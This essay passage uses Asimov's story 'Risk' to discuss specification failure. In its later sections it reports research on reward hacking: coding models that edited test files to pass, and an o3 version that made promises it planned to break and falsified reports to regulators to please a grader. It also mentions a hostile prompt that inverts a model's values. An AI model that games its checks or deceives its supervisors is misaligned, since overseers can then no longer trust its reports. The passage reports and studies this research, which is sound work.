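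Some of these weaknesses would matter to anyone looking for a fault, though the tasks did not involve fault-finding. In research work the models relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which would hinder an investigator who may need to abandon a theory. People do this too. Schloss was so sure the ship had a mechanical failure that he told Calvin her robot was not the point. If someone had gone aboard and started pulling out relays to look for his speck of dust, the Parsec might well have jumped.

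## How far the story illustrates specification failure

The clearest use of "Risk" in technical writing is in Clarke's article on Asimov's laws, which *IEEE Computer* printed in two parts in December 1993 and January 1994. Clarke draws on the story in both parts, for different purposes. He never names it in the text, but his reference lists give "Risk" as the source each time.

### Clarke's two uses of the story

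In the first part, Clarke uses the order to pull "firmly" to show how ambiguous an instruction can be. He then turns to words in the Three Laws themselves, such as "harm". In "Liar!" (1941), a mind-reading robot counts hurt feelings as harm, so it tells people what they want to hear instead of the truth. Clarke argues that a robot needs judgment to understand its orders and to decide how far the Laws apply to a situation. Sometimes it must also judge how much strength to use, such as when restraining a person.

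"Risk" supports only part of Clarke's argument. It shows that orders can be vague, but Clarke needs stories such as "Liar!" to show that the Laws are vague too. The vague word in "Risk" is "firmly", which occurs in a single order that the engineers could have reworded before the next test, whereas the word "harm" is built into every robot's brain.

In the second part, Clarke asks which decisions people should hand over to machines. He considers automation suitable for most structured decisions, those that a known procedure can settle using well-defined data, and leaves unstructured ones to people. His example of an unstructured decision is diagnosis, and he supports it with Calvin's remark that "Find out what's wrong" is an order for a man. Clarke credits the insight to Asimov, although in the story Calvin says this while defending her own conduct.

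Clarke acknowledges that engineers had already built programs that diagnosed faults. He thinks the insight still holds because a problem may be "linguistic rather than technical" and call for common sense instead of expertise. He does not apply this to the Parsec, but it fits, since the trouble there began with an adverb. Clarke also calls the boundary provisional, because research keeps turning unstructured decisions into structured ones. The boundary has since moved, but not quite as he described. In Bi and colleagues' comparison, the AI systems with the fewest fixed steps were the best at finding faults.

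Clarke concludes that no set of rules can reliably constrain robots, and that Asimov's stories together disprove the idea Asimov started from. "Risk" adds little to this case because the Laws cause no trouble in it. Fiction is also weak evidence here, since a writer who needs a plot will look for situations in which the rules break down. Clarke has a better argument when he tries to list all the laws Asimov's robots would need. He adds one law about doing the work they were programmed for and another about building other robots, and he expects the extra complexity to create new problems.

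### What other writers take from Asimov

Writers on AI safety seem to have overlooked "Risk", and nothing suggests that it influenced them. When they discuss Asimov, they usually focus on the Three Laws, often as an example of a badly specified goal. *Beyond Asimov*, for instance, criticizes the First Law for treating safety as a matter for the robot alone. *Runaround* (1942), the story most closely tied to the Laws, also gets more attention than "Risk". For example, it has an entry in ML Anthology, an online collection of machine learning papers.

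For readers worried about machines that do exactly what people tell them, "Risk" is more useful than two of the stories in *I, Robot*. In "Robbie" (1940), a robot nursemaid is gentle with the girl in its care and saves her life, so there is hardly a safety problem to discuss. "Reason" (1941) is more relevant. Its robot refuses to believe that people built it and shuts two engineers out of the control room of a space station, but it keeps the station's dangerous energy beam on target through a storm. All goes well despite the robot's disobedience, whereas the robot in "Risk" obeys its orders and the test fails.

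It is unclear whether "Risk" contributed to the largest collection of such material, *SciFi-Benchmark* (Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani, 2025), which has 9,056 questions about what a robot or AI should do, based on 824 films, series and books. The list of works has separate entries for "Little Lost Robot" and "Escape!" but none for "Risk", though it includes *The Rest of the Robots* and *The Complete Robot*, which both contain the story. The researchers asked a language model to recall the important decisions in each work, without using the texts, and to write questions with good and bad answers. A book's presence on the list therefore does not show that any question came from "Risk".

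Human raters labelled the answers to 51 of the questions, which came from six works, including "Runaround". The researchers compared these labels with the judgments of Gemini 1.5 Pro, now an old model. Where the raters were unanimous, the model agreed with them 79.4 percent of the time without rules and up to 95.8 percent with a set of rules. The raters found the fictional machines' decisions acceptable only 21.2 percent of the time.

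Sermanet and colleagues also had a model label the reasons for bad decisions in 13,058 moments from the fiction. Misinterpreted directives were the most common reason, at 14.8 percent, followed by utilitarian calculation at 14.6 percent. The researchers consider this common plot unrealistic because current models can identify what people mean. They suggest that an AI that makes trivial mistakes about its instructions is unlikely to be broadly powerful.

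If they are right, the robot in "Risk" is a poor guide to advanced AI. But they only had a model judge written answers. They did not test whether a model that knows what people want will do it, or whether a robot can turn "firmly" into a suitable force. Robots still choose how much force to use by whatever standard their training supplies.

### Wiener's warning and King Midas

A specification failure is a bad result that occurs because the instruction or objective given to a machine did not capture what people wanted. The mathematician Norbert Wiener described the danger in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), five years after "Risk" appeared. He warned people who use a machine they cannot effectively interfere with to make certain that its purpose is one "which we really desire", in a sentence quoted in BBC Science Focus' *How to make AI that works, for us*. AI safety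 writers claim Wiener as a forerunner. *Norbert Wiener's Paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes a strong overlap between his article and the forum's discussions of AI risk.

Wiener took several examples from tales in which magic is "literal-minded". In one, a boy enchants a broom to carry water, and it nearly drowns him before his master comes home. Wiener also imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner goes bankrupt because he learns six months too late that he should have stopped production. Both examples resemble the stop condition in the robot's order more than the word "firmly", because the harm comes from an action that continues too long.

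Wiener pointed out that people may have the power to change what a machine is doing but lack the information they need to use that power. He compared them to a patient with sound muscles who cannot stand up because he cannot feel his body's position. This describes Black's predicament well, since he can shut down the hyperfield but cannot tell which way of doing it is safe. Wiener also worried that fast machines would do their damage before people could react, but speed was not the problem on the Parsec, where the robot sat motionless at the bar.

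The computer scientist Stuart Russell illustrates the same danger with King Midas, who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold. Conn (2016) reports in *Artificial Intelligence and the King Midas Problem* that Russell imagines a robot that pursues the wrong objective "brilliantly" and destroys mankind as a result. The men at Hyper Base made a different mistake from Midas, whose wish was clear but included his food, drink and relatives. Their order was unclear and didn't specify how hard to pull.

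Russell doubts that people can specify objectives "completely and correctly", so he wants machines to be uncertain about what people want. He and his colleagues describe the arrangement as a game between a person and a robot. The robot's only purpose is to satisfy the person, but it has to learn how by watching. It treats a request as evidence of what the person wants, and it might respond to Midas's wish by asking whether he was sure. Such a robot might have watched a person work the Parsec's bar and copied the force. It would also have had a reason to let go when Black told it to, since his order would have been new evidence of what he wanted. However, a robot frozen in the way Asimov describes could not have heard him.

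By Wiener's standard, the failed test is a specification failure. The men wanted the ship to jump, and an order to pull "firmly" did not specify everything the jump required. A human pilot would have managed well enough with the same words by supplying a human idea of firmness, which the order left out. The robot's lack of common sense is therefore not the whole explanation. Whether an instruction is complete depends on who receives it, and the men worded theirs as if a person would be at the controls.

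### Why the robot was not gaming its order

Specification gaming, a narrower idea, means meeting the stated objective in a way that defeats its purpose. Researchers also call it reward hacking when the objective is a training reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes two language models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, trained on programming tasks. The training rewarded any solution that passed automatic tests, and both models learned to change the test files instead of solving the problems.

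The programming models had found an easier way to earn the same reward, but the robot gained nothing by bending the bar. Asimov gives it no score to raise, and it did not exploit a loophole. Its pull resembles the models' behavior in that it was firm, as ordered, but defeated the purpose of the order. The robot would have been gaming its order if it had tampered with the control board to falsely report two passages through hyperspace, so that it could stop holding the bar.

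### Machines that know what people want

Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI studied a problem that is almost the reverse of the one in "Risk". During training, an automatic grader scores a model's answers. The model may learn to do what its developers intend, or whatever it predicts the grader will reward. The two kinds of model behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend.

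To tell them apart, the researchers made the grader and the developers disagree. They wrote thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos, and trained two copies of the same model on them. In one experiment, the first copy learned that the grader rewards finishing a task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The second copy learned the reverse. The documents described what each party wanted but not how a model behaved, so that the copies would have no behavior to imitate. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would have been less reliable because a model may recognize this as a test.

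The measure is the difference between the two copies. If R is the rate at which a copy does what one party wants and the other opposes, then:

gap = R(grader wants it, leadership opposes it) − R(grader opposes it, leadership wants it)

A large positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. The researchers first tried the method on models they had trained to please the grader, the users or the leadership. The method identified the right party in most cases, although the model trained to please users often still leaned slightly towards the grader.

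They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3, an older model, from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, and it could finish its task only by breaking the promise. These were the results:

| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader wanted the task finished | Broke the promise when the grader wanted honesty | Gap |
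|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version broke its promise about as often before learning anything from the documents as after learning that the grader wanted the task finished, so the documents did not make it dishonest. Learning that the grader wanted honesty did change its behaviour. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, showed the same pattern.

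The researchers also used harmless matters of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks, and averaged the results over 14 sets of tasks. The late version again sided with the grader more than the early one did. When the documents described a conflict between users and leadership instead, the gap changed comparatively little, so the model had not just become more responsive to instructions. The evidence comes from a single training run and mostly short programming tasks, and the extra training on documents may have changed the models in other ways.

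The robot on the Parsec did not know how hard people wanted it to pull, and nothing suggests that it would have ignored them if it had known. The late version of o3 failed differently. In one example the researchers selected, it recalled that leadership counted any broken commitment as a failure, reasoned that the tests would decide its grade, and made a promise it already planned to break. Clearer wording would not have helped, because the model had understood what leadership wanted.

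The mind-reading robot in Asimov's "Liar!" is a better comparison than the one in "Risk". It knows the truth but says something else because of how its listeners will react. But its motive is to spare their feelings, and it has no grader to please.

### Is "Risk" a good teaching example?

"Risk" has advantages for a teacher. The trouble begins with one ordinary word, and students can easily picture a machine pulling too hard and bending a bar. The robot is not malicious, so the teacher does not need to explain why a machine would turn against people. The story of King Midas has the same moral, but most people can tell themselves they would never make such a greedy wish, whereas almost anyone might tell a helper to pull something firmly.

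The ending weakens the story as an illustration, because a reader could easily conclude from it that people only need to word their orders more exactly. Calvin proposes specifying fifty-five pounds as the cure, and nobody contradicts her. But exact wording covers only the details that someone has thought of, and it does nothing about a machine that understands its instructions and acts to get a grader's approval instead.

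Sermanet and colleagues provide some indirect evidence on longer and more detailed instructions. They gave Gemini 1.5 Pro different sets of rules and asked it which answers broke them. They then repeated the test with a hostile prompt that told the model to reverse its ideas of good and bad. The table gives the share of its judgments that matched those of the human raters:

| Rules | Length in characters | Normal prompt | Hostile prompt |
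|---|---|---|---|
| Three Laws | 370 | 91.0% | 70.9% |
| Three Laws, amended once by an AI model | 650 | 95.8% | 45.0% |
| 128 rules written by an AI model and amended up to ten times | 309,457 | 91.5% | 92.3% |

With a normal prompt, the longest set of rules did hardly better than the Three Laws, although it was more than 800 times as long. Its advantage appeared when the model could no longer rely on its own sense of right and wrong. The researchers suggest that short rules leave more to the model's interpretation and specify too little if the model does not behave as expected. But adding detail did not always help. Amending the Three Laws raised the score with the normal prompt and lowered it sharply with the hostile one. The comparison with "fifty-five pounds" is loose because these were ethical rules, not orders to move a machine.

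Besides better wording, another remedy is to teach robots when and how to refuse orders. According to Scientific American's *Why Robots Must Learn to Tell Us “No”*, they need to learn this because people will always give some faulty or confused instructions. A robot that can refuse is less obedient, a tradeoff Wiener recognized when he compared intelligent machines to slaves, whose masters wanted them to be both clever and obedient. "Complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together," he wrote. Calvin wants robots to have both, at least when she tells Black that the robot pilot understood enough and only needed a better order.

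A teacher could use the weak ending by asking students to rewrite the order before discussing it. Most would probably replace "firmly" with a number, as Calvin does. The teacher could then ask what the robot would do if it pulled with exactly fifty-five pounds and the ship still did not move.
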